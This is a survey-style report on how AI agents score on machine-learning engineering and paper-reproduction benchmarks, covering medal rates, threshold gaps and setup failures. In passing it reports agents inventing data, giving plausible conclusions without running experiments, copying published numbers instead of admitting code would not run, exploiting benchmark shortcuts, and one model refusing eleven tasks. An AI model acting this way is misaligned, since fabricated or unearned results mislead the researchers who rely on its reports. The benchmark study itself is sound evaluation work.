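| FM Agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2025 | 3.1 | 45.3 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| MARS (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 2026 | 1.3 | 32.9 | 9.8 | 56.0 |
| MLEvolve (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 2026 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 10.7 | 65.3 |
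| Pro² Agent, 24 hours | 2026 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent, 48 hours | 2026 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 76.0 |

Most systems still miss a medal most often because their entry is valid but does not beat the median. The share of attempts that ended this way stayed near half for ML-Master and FM Agent, even though nearly all their entries were valid, and fell only with the 2026 systems. With a 24-hour limit, 12 of Pro² Agent's 75 entries did not beat the median, and 10 beat it without winning a medal. With 48 hours, it won four more medals, but the number of entries above the median stayed at 63. There was only one run at each time limit, so chance may explain some of the four extra medals.

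R&D-Agent is an exception. It won more medals than ML-Master, even though ML-Master had far more valid entries. Almost half of R&D-Agent's attempts produced nothing valid, but about two-thirds of its valid entries earned a medal, compared with fewer than a third of ML-Master's.

The gap between the valid-entry rate and the medal rate has narrowed since o1-preview. It was 66 percentage points for o1-preview, 53 for FM Agent and 29 for Pro² Agent at 24 hours. The ratio of the valid-entry rate to the medal rate fell from 4.9 to 2.2 and then 1.4 across the same three agents.

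*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest medal rate on all 75 competitions. Its system, PRAXIST, passes tested findings from one generation of parallel agents to the next and won medals in 80.0% of the competitions. In the same paper, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, won medals in 73.3% when run with Claude Opus 4.8. That figure counts as failures five tasks left unscored after a screen for severe cheating.

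The 80.0% is hard to compare with the other results because it comes from the highest-scoring official attempt on each task. If those attempts were chosen by their hidden test scores, PRAXIST had an advantage that a real competitor lacks. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by its test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. PRAXIST's lead over Claude Code was only five medals, and each system ran through the benchmark once.

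### What else changed

The rise from 17% to 76% reflects better scaffolds and, in many cases, faster hardware, as well as better models. In 2024 hardware made little difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second. By 2026 agents could make good use of extra GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their agent for 24 hours on 30 of the competitions, and its medal rate rose from 41.1% with one GPU to 57.8% with eight. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 on the same eight GPUs raised it to 72.2%.

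Agents may also have learned from published solutions, since Kaggle winners often explain their methods online and those posts may be in the models' training data. Chan and colleagues rewrote the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognize, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.4% against 8.5%). This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not rely on remembered solutions, but it is not good evidence about later models. Some newer agents, including Pro² Agent, also search the web for methods, which makes it harder to rule out help from old solutions.

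Harder competitions mainly reduce the quality of an agent's entries rather than its chance of producing a valid one. *MARS* (2026) lists separate results for the 22 easiest competitions, which an experienced engineer could solve sensibly in under two hours, excluding training time. InternAgent, a 2025 system, won medals in 62.1% of attempts on these competitions and 36.4% overall. That implies a medal rate of about 26% on the other 53 competitions, where it still produced valid entries about 95% of the time. PRAXIST's medal rate also fell as difficulty increased, from 90.9% on the easiest group to 81.6% on the middle group and 60.0% on the hardest.

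These differences make scores on a subset a poor substitute for scores on the full benchmark. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports medals on 85.71% of its chosen subset, but this does not show that its system would beat PRAXIST on all 75 tasks.

### Choosing which entry to submit

An agent may write dozens of working programs for one competition and must decide which to submit without seeing the test scores. It usually holds back part of the training data, tests each program on that part and submits the one that scores best. However, Chan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell as a run continued, because AIDE had replaced a better entry with a worse one.

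Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much this matters. Usually, each program splits the data and reports its own score, so it can look good because of an easy split or a scoring bug that produces a perfect result. In their alternative, the system splits the labeled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. The agent never sees the labels in the last two parts, and a separate process scores the programs.

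With the fixed split, the agent won medals in 57.8% of attempts after 24 hours, compared with 46.5% without it. Two more days of work widened the gap, raising the medal rate to 61.1% with the fixed split and 47.5% without it.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the main problem was noisy scoring. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, meaning that agents tuned their programs to quirks of the validation data. If overfitting were the cause, choosing the final entry on the data that had guided the search should have worked much worse than choosing it on fresh data, but the difference was small. At least some of the loss between a working entry and a competitive one therefore comes from poor measurement, which led the agent to pass over something better that it had already written.

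### Is a medal a good yardstick?

A medal rate records only whether each entry won a medal. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide. It tested six search strategies, all using a small Qwen model, on 17 of the easier competitions. Three runs of each strategy per competition gave 306 final entries.

In a competition to recognize cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. Bronze goes to the top 10%, or 122 teams, so only a perfect score wins any medal. An entry that scored 0.99996 ranked at the 87.7th percentile and won nothing. A competition to detect insults had only 50 teams, and its top five places earn gold. Seventeen of the 18 entries there won gold, accounting for more than half of the experiment's 31 golds. Nine of the 17 competitions produced no medals, so a medal rate cannot measure any progress on them.

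Agents can also rank differently by gold medals than by average rank. The table compares AIDE alone with two strategies that first predict what each candidate program would print if run. "Pairwise" compares four candidates two at a time until one is left, while "Fusion" combines the four into a new program. The percentile is the share of human entries that a submission beats, and an invalid submission counts as zero.

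| Strategy | Valid entry | Gold | Any medal | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 78.4% | 11.8% | 21.6% | 36.9 |
| Pairwise | 92.2% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 96.1% | 5.9% | 21.6% | 47.2 |

AIDE alone won six golds to Fusion's three, but its mean percentile was about ten points lower. The difference in golds is weak evidence because the counts are so small, and the overall medal rate does not distinguish the two.

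Ko and colleagues prefer the mean percentile for these reasons, but it combines how often an agent submits a valid entry with how well its valid entries rank. Among valid entries alone, AIDE averaged the 47.0th percentile and Fusion the 49.1st, so most of Fusion's ten-point lead in the overall mean came from submitting valid entries more often. Where human scores are close together, a small difference in score can also change the percentile a lot. In a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th.

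Much stronger agents also rank differently depending on the measure. On the 30 competitions that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used, CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts, against 72.2% for the best version of their own system. But their system had the higher mean percentile (81.5 against 72.7) and won gold more often (41.1% against 16.7%).

Sometimes a run is only slightly below a medal threshold. Chen and colleagues describe a MARS run in an eye-disease competition that stayed at 0.9194 for several hours when silver required 0.9196. A medal rate is still a useful measure of how often an agent reaches a demanding human standard, but readers also need the valid-entry rate and the share above the median to see where the agent loses attempts.

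### Starting well and finishing well

MLAgentBench, which Qian Huang and colleagues published in 2024, has a lower threshold for success. It has 13 tasks, each with a simple working solution, and an agent succeeds if it improves on that solution by at least 10%. The difficulty depends on the starting point. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while raising it from 80% to 88% removes two-fifths.

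The best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average. Success rates ranged from 100% on older, well-known datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions. The models may have seen many solutions to the older problems in training, or the recent competitions may simply be harder. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. On some tasks, an agent failed to make even a modest improvement in every attempt, despite starting with working code. MLAgentBench's own scaffold, MLAB, later won medals in only 0.8% of attempts on MLE-bench.

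RE-Bench compares agents with people who have the same amount of time. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released it in 2024. Its seven research-engineering tasks include speeding up code for a graphics processor and training GPT-2 to answer questions. In each task, the starting code provided scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. If the starting code reached 40 on some metric and the reference solution reached 60, an agent that reached 55 would score 0.75. An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

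The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Of these attempts, 82% improved on the starting code, but only 24% matched or beat the reference solution. Skilled people also often make progress without reaching a strong result, as they did on PaperBench.

The agents outscored the experts only when time was short. With two hours per task, the best agents achieved four times the experts' score. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they achieved twice the best agent's score. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person but gained less from additional time. On PaperBench, o1 likewise led the human participants early on but then fell behind.

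These RE-Bench results are for 2024 models, and agents now gain more from long runs, at least on Kaggle problems. The best version of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system won medals in 54.4% of attempts after three hours, 72.2% after 24 hours and 76.7% after 72 hours. Most of that improvement came in the first 24 hours, and no human experts worked to the same time limits.

PostTrainBench gives a more recent comparison with strong human work. An agent receives a base language model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and must train it to do well on a particular test. The benchmark covers 28 combinations of four models and seven tests. Chen and colleagues list a weighted average score of 41.8 for the best agent, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code with a ten-hour limit. The instruction-following versions that the models' developers released average 51.1.

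That average hides large differences between tests. The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94.4 on calling software functions, above the developers' 85.0, but only 7.5 on competition mathematics, far below the developers' 29.2. The developers had to make a single model that was good at many things rather than at one narrow target, but they did not have to finish in ten hours.

### What a supplied metric leaves out

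All these benchmarks specify in advance what the agent should measure. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a metric, whereas in real research, people often have to work out the data and the metric themselves. Xin and colleagues describe a similar division of labor for systems like theirs, in which people choose the direction, define the metric and check validity while agents run many experiments.

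A metric also helps during the work. After each change, the agent can measure whether its program improved and keep the better version. It does not need to understand why the change helped, so many quick attempts can make up for weak judgment. An agent replicating a paper cannot work this way. If its accuracy is three points below the published figure, the cause might be a bug, a missing preprocessing step or an error in the paper. Switching to a stronger method might close the gap, which would be fine on Kaggle but would invalidate the replication.

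Pro² Agent's 29-point gap between valid entries and medals is a shortfall against human competitors, since the score of a Kaggle entry below the median is usually a correct measurement of a mediocre model. The gap between code and results on PaperBench is a shortfall in correct findings, because a failed replication can lead to a false conclusion about whether the paper's claim is true.

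## What happens when every part of an experiment must be right at once?

An experiment supports a conclusion only if the design tests the question, the code runs and carries out the design, and the conclusion follows from the output. EXP-Bench scores these parts separately and together. In 2025, the two best agents it tested met between 16% and 35% of the criteria for design and code, but got every part right in at most 0.5% of fully checked runs. Stronger agents in 2026 do better, though the evidence comes from other sciences, where the best agent fully reproduced 14% of a set of published experiments.

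### How EXP-Bench grades an experiment

Kon and colleagues took 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. An agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code repository, without the files that would reveal the answer. In one task, the agent must conclude how PPO and Q-learning, two reinforcement-learning methods, compare in training time and score. The agent has to write the missing scripts, which is less work than writing the whole codebase, as agents must do in PaperBench. It has four Nvidia A40 graphics processors and 40 minutes, although some runs exceeded the time limit.

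An LLM judge first searches the agent's log for three kinds of cheating: opening the original paper, using version control to look up other versions of the code, and inventing data. The grading then covers four parts:

- **Design:** the share of the paper's experimental variables (what to change, hold constant and measure) that also appear in the agent's plan
- **Implementation:** the share of required steps that the agent's code changes carry out
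- **Conclusion:** right or wrong
- **Execution:** whether the code runs in a clean environment and produces the expected outputs

The design and implementation scores include partial credit within each task, so a design score of 16% doesn't mean that 16% of the designs were correct.

### Two agents, part by part

Both agents below used the OpenHands scaffold. Scores are in percent.

| Score | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
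|---|---|---|
| Design | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| Implementation | 35.0 | 20.3 |
| Conclusion | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| Execution | 33.2 | 15.0 |
| Implementation and execution together | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Everything correct and executable | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Number of runs checked for execution | 235 | 420 |

Rerunning code takes a long time, so Kon and colleagues checked execution on only some of the runs, after discarding those that had failed the cheating check. Multiplying the percentages by the number of checked runs gives the number of successes. Claude's code ran in 78 of 235 runs, the implementation was also acceptable in 35, and everything was right in one. For o3-mini, the corresponding counts were 63 of 420, 12 and two.

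Kon and colleagues rank o3-mini first, but it succeeded twice and Claude once, a difference too small to show which agent is better. Claude was about five times as likely to write an acceptable implementation that ran, but o3-mini reached the right conclusion more often and its designs scored slightly higher.

### Why the single scores overstate

An execution check alone gives credit to any code that runs, including mock code that leaves out the real experiment. The published percentages imply that, across seven combinations of model and scaffold, code ran in 246 of 1,414 checked runs, but only 56 of those 246 (about 23%) also had an acceptable implementation. With Amazon's Nova Pro model, code ran in 54 runs across the two scaffolds, and none of them had an acceptable implementation.

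Conclusion scores are just as easy to overrate. The o3-mini agent drew the right conclusion on 21.0% of tasks, yet only 2.9% of its checked runs combined an acceptable implementation with working code. Many of its correct conclusions probably did not come from a complete experiment. When the question is whether a new method beats an older one, there are only a few possible answers, and a model can guess that the paper's proposed method came out ahead. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the paper.

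Kon and colleagues found that agents in OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, which raised their design and implementation scores. Scores that required two parts to be right at once varied less than scores for single parts.

The design score can also be too harsh. The judge compares the agent's variables with those in the original paper, so an agent that planned a different but reasonable experiment could lose marks.

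### From 20.6% to 0.2%

Kon and colleagues also applied the requirements one after another to the runs checked for execution, averaging over agents:

| Requirement added | Score |
|---|---|
| The log passes the cheating check | 20.6% |
| The design and the conclusion are both correct | 3.7% |
| The implementation is correct | 0.4% |
| The code runs | 0.2% |

The second row adds both the design and conclusion requirements, so these figures don't separate their contributions to the 16.9-point drop. Requiring a correct implementation then removes about nine-tenths of the remaining runs, and requiring working code removes half of those still left. This last drop is small in percentage points partly because so few runs remained. Two-thirds of Claude's checked runs and 85% of o3-mini's failed the execution check when it was applied alone.

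The starting figure of 20.6% is hard to interpret. It does not seem to be the share of runs that passed the cheating check, because Kon and colleagues had already discarded the runs that failed it before they checked execution. The final figure of 0.2% is clearer, since it matches the seven agents' three complete successes in 1,414 checked runs.

The 40-minute limit is too short for many training jobs, but it probably explains only part of the agents' difficulty in getting every part of an experiment right. Half of o3-mini's runs in OpenHands ended within about 23 minutes. Agents in the IterativeAgent scaffold, which discourages early stopping, often used all their time and still never got every part right. Kon and colleagues found little relationship between an agent's running time and its overall performance.

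Tasks with more graded items are also harder to get entirely right. The 461 tasks contain 12,737 separately graded items, or about 28 each. If an agent got 95% of the items right and its errors were independent, it would get every item right on only about 24% of tasks.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The EXP-Bench results come from models that were already outdated by 2026. The conference version that Kon and colleagues published that year still reports a 0.5% rate of complete success. Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models against similarly strict standards, but their tasks come mostly from outside machine learning. They can show whether the pattern persists, but not how much newer models would improve on the EXP-Bench scores.

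#### Physics: PRBench

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce numerical results from 30 physics papers. They received each paper with instructions, wrote all the code and submitted their results as tables of numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every result, and a grading agent compared each submission with the physicists' code and data.

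The best of six agents was GPT-5.3-Codex running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Its scores, averaged over three runs per task, were:

| Part | Score | Weight | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 78% | 5% | 3.9 |
| Correct code | 43% | 30% | 12.9 |
| Matching the reference data | 21% | 60% | 12.6 |
| Submitting everything required | 92% | 5% | 4.6 |
| Overall | | | 34.0 |

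Because the data count for 60% of the overall score, it reflects results more than PaperBench's score did in 2025, when nearly all the points came from code. With equal weights, the same agent would have scored 58.5% for the same work.

A run counts as a complete success only if all four scores are above 90%. None of the six agents managed this on any task. With only 30 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is almost 10% could still score zero by chance, so the result doesn't prove that success was impossible.

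Small mistakes could ruin an otherwise sound program. In one task, the agent omitted a factor of *i* (the square root of −1) from one term, which made every number in the result invalid. In another, it skipped a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a simulated light pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left almost nothing in the output window.

Other mistakes affected only some of the results. An agent working on the structure of atomic nuclei replaced equations that solve for the particles and the forces on them together with a simpler model that used fixed forces. The model's overall binding energies and nuclear sizes were reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was half a million. Qiu and colleagues note that such programs often finish without an error message. The agents rarely tested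 them on simpler problems with known answers, and some filled in missing results with invented data.

#### Six scientific fields: PaperBenchX

*PAPERBENCHX*, which UniPat AI released in October 2026, has 93 tasks. Most involve physical simulation, such as modeling antennas or light in tiny waveguides, and others come from chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Agents have 4 to 72 hours per task (median 7) and must use specialist scientific software. As on PaperBench, graders count only the files produced by their rerun.

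The rubrics divide the work into modeling (setting up the right system), execution (running the required calculations) and validation (analyzing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim). A task counts as fully reproduced if its weighted total is above 90%. These are the results for four of the ten agents, in percent:

| Agent | Modeling | Execution | Validation | Average total | Fully reproduced |
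|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 14.0 (13 tasks) |
| Fable 5.1 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 58.2 | 12.9 (12 tasks) |
| Opus 5 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 7.5 (7 tasks) |
| HY3 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 2.2 (2 tasks) |

The top two are too close to rank, and Fable 5.1's results include Opus 5's work on 11 tasks that Fable refused.

Scores are much higher throughout than on EXP-Bench, but the pattern is the same. GPT-6 Astra earned well over half the available credit but fully reproduced only about one task in seven. Of the 930 attempts by all ten agents, 304 scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, but only 53 of those 304 counted as full reproductions.

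On 71 of the 93 tasks, all ten agents failed. The agents produced 80 full reproductions in total, at least 58 of them on the same 11 tasks. If those 80 successes had been equally likely on every attempt, we would expect only about 38 tasks to remain unsolved. Part of the low success rate therefore reflects papers that are hard for every agent, rather than random errors that another attempt would fix.

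### The antenna that differed from its plan

One task asked agents to simulate eight small antennas in a smartphone that must all work at the same time without interfering with one another. GPT-6 Astra simulated both required versions, and the calculations converged, meaning further refinement barely changed the answer. Several measurements met their targets, including some for gain and isolation between the antennas.

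However, the simulated antennas did not match the frequency response in the paper and failed the efficiency tests. The agent had recorded a critical length in its list of parameters but did not use it in the structure it simulated. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, a Chinese news article, compares this to copying a dimension correctly from a blueprint and then not building to it. The run took 187 turns and 2.83 hours and scored 43.5%.

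A grader who checked only the parameter list would have found the correct length, and one who checked only for convergence would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, a grader would have had to compare the list with the simulated structure. There may have been other problems, since Opus 5 also missed the main target on this task after 450 turns.

A late change can cause a similar mismatch. In a different antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected a port's direction after its last complete rerun and, according to 黄, submitted the changed workflow without fully rechecking it. It had also left a square out of a formula. It scored 13.2% overall and zero on validation.

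### How much of the gap comes from the threshold?

The 45-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's average total (59.1%) and its rate of full reproduction (14.0%) is a threshold gap. An average of 59.1% could include anywhere from 0 to 61 full reproductions, depending on how the scores are spread across tasks.

Some of the gap could come from near misses. A typical rubric in *PAPERBENCHX* has 38 criteria. If all of them had equal weight, an agent could miss three and still pass, but it would fail if it missed four.

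But near misses can't account for most of the gap. If GPT-6 Astra's 13 successes each scored between 90% and 100%, its other 80 tasks must have averaged between 52% and 54%. The unsuccessful attempts by all ten agents averaged about 45%. In a task about coupling light into a chip, the two highest scores were 73.1% and 72.9%, so no agent would have passed even with a pass mark of 75%. These averages don't show how many tasks scored between 80% and 90%, so we can't tell from them how much a slightly lower pass mark would raise the success rate.

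The threshold also demands more of validation than of the other parts. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much weight validation carries. If validation had a share *v* of the total weight and modeling had all the rest, GPT-6 Astra's scores would have to satisfy

52.76*v* + 72.72(1 − *v*) = 59.08

which gives *v* = 0.68. Using the execution score in place of modeling gives 0.62, so validation carries roughly two-thirds of the weight, assuming that the weights are similar across tasks. An agent with perfect modeling and execution would then need about 85% on validation to pass. If it had scored 80% on both of the other parts, it would need about 95%.

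This helps explain why only 53 of the 304 attempts with good modeling and execution passed. The 304 attempts had an average validation score of 58.4%, far below either requirement. The pass mark is strict, but most of these attempts also had substantial failures in the part that tests the paper's claim.

The three benchmarks define full success differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable. EXP-Bench requires every part to be fully correct, and PRBench requires more than 90% on each of four parts. In *PAPERBENCHX*, a strong part can make up for a weaker one, so the same work could pass there and fail on the other two.

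A high threshold makes sense for research because one wrong term can invalidate a result, as the missing factor of *i* did. But a threshold on a weighted total is a crude way to check that the essential parts are right. An agent could miss a decisive criterion that carries 5% of the weight and still pass, or get the main finding right and fail because of several minor omissions. A better rule would require the agent to meet every criterion that establishes the main finding and give partial credit for the rest.

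Even with a strict threshold, 100% is not necessarily the right comparison. Experts ran a reference solution for every task in both 2026 benchmarks, so the required results were obtainable. But those experts also helped define the tasks and could refine their solutions before the tests began. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how often another specialist, given only the paper and the same few hours, would score above 90%.

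## How often do agents fail before the experiment runs?

When an agent writes its own code, a low score may come from bad code or from a failure to get anything running. Benchmarks that supply a paper's working code help separate these causes. On one of them, CORE-Bench, the best agent of 2024 solved 58% of tasks when it received a ready-made software environment and 21% when it had to build one. By 2026, several agents solved at least 97% without that help. Recent machine-learning code that needs a GPU is harder to set up. In a 2026 test on such code, none of four agents got more than half of the repositories running on a GPU.

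### What can break

Research code relies on packages (libraries of other people's code), which in turn rely on other packages, a particular version of the programming language and the operating system. Siegel and colleagues list several common problems: authors don't record which versions they used, they worked on a different kind of processor or operating system, or their old packages don't work with new hardware. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites one study in which only 25% of the R files in a public archive ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90% of published notebooks (files that mix code with its output) did not document the packages they needed.

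Files can also be missing. A result may depend on a checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model), and anyone without it has to repeat the training. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what authors had released with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that 33% came with code, data and weights, another 44% lacked the weights, and 13% lacked the code.

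Even a complete repository may run only on its author's computer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) often found scripts that looked for data in a folder on the author's machine, and some that called outdated functions. Other failures come from the machine the code is moved to. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that crashed because its folder's path was too long for the 108-byte limit on addresses used to connect processes. Several agents diagnosed the problem and fixed it by loading the data in a single process.

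### One failure, step by step

Siegel and colleagues published the log of a 2024 agent, GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. It had to run a simulation of an epidemic spreading through a network, but it got stuck on a single package.

1. The agent read the instructions and the script, then tried to install the packages listed in requirements.txt, the usual place for them in Python projects. The repository had no such file.
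2. It installed two packages that the script seemed to need and ran the script, which stopped because a third package, network-diffusion, was missing.
3. It found that package on the web and installed version 0.14.4.
4. The script stopped again, because it needed a component called MultiSpreading that version 0.14.4 did not contain. The authors had used version 0.6.
5. The agent searched the installed package for the component, reread the script and tried to run one of the repository's notebooks instead, but it didn't have the software for notebooks.
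6. It realized that it might need an older version and searched the web for the right one, but reached its $4 spending limit before finding it.

The research code was fine, and installing version 0.6 would probably have fixed this error. But the repository didn't record the version number, and Siegel and colleagues note that a person could also have struggled to find it.

A larger budget seldom helped a stuck agent. On the tasks set aside for development, raising the limit from $4 to $10 increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%. On the test tasks, its successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and its failed attempts cost $2.59.

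### What setup cost in 2024

CORE-Bench covers 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, half of them reserved for testing. A typical question asks for a neural network's accuracy after ten rounds of training. The questions are the same at all three difficulty levels, but the agent gets less help at each harder level. AutoGPT, in the last column, is the general-purpose scaffold that Siegel and colleagues used to build CORE-Agent.

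| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | GPT-4o mini, CORE-Agent | GPT-4o, AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a finished run | Find the answers | 60.0% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Medium | The code, with a Dockerfile (a recipe for building the right environment) and instructions | Run a supplied command and find the answers | 57.8% | 32.6% | 37.8% |
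| Hard | The code, data and a README file | Install the packages, work out the command, run it and find the answers | 21.5% | 16.3% | 6.7% |

The best agent's score fell 2.2 points, or one task out of 45, when it had to run a supplied environment. It fell another 36.3 points when the agent had to build the environment itself, which accounts for about 94% of the total loss between the Easy and Hard levels.

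This comparison is unusually direct evidence about one step, because the papers and questions are the same at every level. It slightly overstates how much installing packages lowers scores, since the Hard level also withholds the command that runs the experiment. Agents had other difficulties besides setup. Even when given the finished output, the best agent failed 40% of tasks, often because it took the answer from the wrong figure.

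GPT-4o mini lost more at the Medium level. In one logged run, it ignored the instruction to use the supplied environment and kept trying to install the packages manually until it ran out of room for more text.

### From 21% to 100%

In December 2025 the benchmark's maintainers published a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% at the Hard level in their CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 78%.

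Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. The maintainers regraded eight tasks as correct because the grader had penalized tiny rounding differences or the question had more than one reasonable answer. They dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95% and left two real failures, which the maintainers attributed to package conflicts and difficulty identifying the relevant results.

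Both the model and the scaffold contributed to this improvement. In Claude Code, before any regrading, Sonnet 4 scored 47%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. But Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The maintainers suspect that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code.

Nadgir and colleagues then checked whether agents had earned their high scores. They found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, an agent could copy the answer from a results file already in the repository. They removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent, Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, solved all 39, and several others solved 38. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a separate set, mostly from engineering and physics. The high scores therefore did not depend on the shortcuts.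 A poor match between model and scaffold could still lower a score sharply. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the 39 tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 51% in CORE-Agent.

Setup caused few of the failures that remained. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures from 390 attempts by cause. Six attempts failed because packages would not install, and 14 timed out after repeated unsuccessful fixes. Even if all 14 began with a setup problem, setup would account for failures in only about 5% of attempts. The largest group, 18 failures, came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity.

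Setup still causes most of the interruptions. In another experiment, five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 as an agent. The agent met 122 obstacles in its 25 sessions, 74 of them during setup, and finished 19 sessions without help. Sessions without the agent lasted about twice as long. In a comparison with people working alone, the agent at least partly resolved 112 of 114 obstacles, while the people left 11 of 60 unresolved. The evaluators' own notes are less favorable to the agent. They list 30 obstacles, and the evaluators had to step in for ten of them.

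### Why did Codex score 97% on one test and 62% on another?

Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex on 221 tasks from 54 social-science papers. Claude Code solved 93.4% of the tasks and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code solved every task in 78.0% of the papers and Codex in 35.8%.

Claude Code repaired every broken script and always produced an answer. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks, even though Alizadeh and colleagues had given it extra instructions for building a runnable script. It often failed to install missing R packages or correct file paths. When it did answer, it was right 75.5% of the time. If it had done equally well on the remaining tasks, it would have trailed Claude Code by 18 points instead of 31, so setup failures explain less than half of the gap.

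A setup failure can make an agent fail every task from a paper. Codex got 62.1% of tasks right. If its errors were independent, it would get a paper with four tasks (about the average) fully correct only 15% of the time. It actually did so for 35.8% of papers, so its errors were concentrated in certain papers, and shared setup problems are a likely reason.

Codex's 62.1% is weak evidence of a general inability to repair code, because the same model and scaffold solved 97.4% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web searches and access to outside folders, while Nadgir and colleagues allowed full access to both. The version of the scaffold can also affect accuracy, since Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in one version of Codex than in another.

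The scores also don't estimate how much of social science an agent could reproduce, because Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible due to missing data or code. Claude Code and Codex both recognized all ten as impossible. When they also received the original paper, their accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and 90.0%, respectively, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the code could not run.

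### Less tidy code

CORE-Bench is easier than much real work because Siegel and colleagues chose code that they could run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark by Ben Bogin and colleagues, uses little-known GitHub repositories for language research, with a median of 14 "stars" from users. Experts solved 45 full tasks, many of which involved running an experiment on a new dataset. To create 152 smaller problems, Bogin and colleagues removed parts of the experts' solutions, ran the remaining code in advance and asked agents to fill in what was missing. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored 46.1% on the smaller problems and 16.3% on the full tasks.

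The agent had the most trouble preparing data, where it solved 27% of the problems, and with configuration, where it solved 38%. It solved 54% of the problems with package dependencies, 61% of those involving other errors and 73% of those that required running GPU code on an ordinary processor. Bogin and colleagues suggest that agents do better when an error message identifies the fault. Agents have no similar guide to loading an unfamiliar dataset, and they often invented settings for a script instead of reading its code. The data problems also took more work, since the experts' solutions averaged 23 lines of code, compared with four for dependencies.

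*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents set up 44 machine-learning repositories created since 2024. The code needs GPUs and often includes parts that the user must compile. The agent starts with GPU drivers but no machine-learning software. After it finishes, hidden tests check whether the software can detect the GPU and whether the repository's own training or inference program runs. Each percentage below excludes repositories to which the test doesn't apply.

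| Agent | GPU detected | Runs without a GPU | Runs on one GPU | Runs on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 79.5% | 58.6% | 44.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 51.7% | 41.9% | 37.5% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 90.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| NexAU, DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 93.2% | 55.2% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

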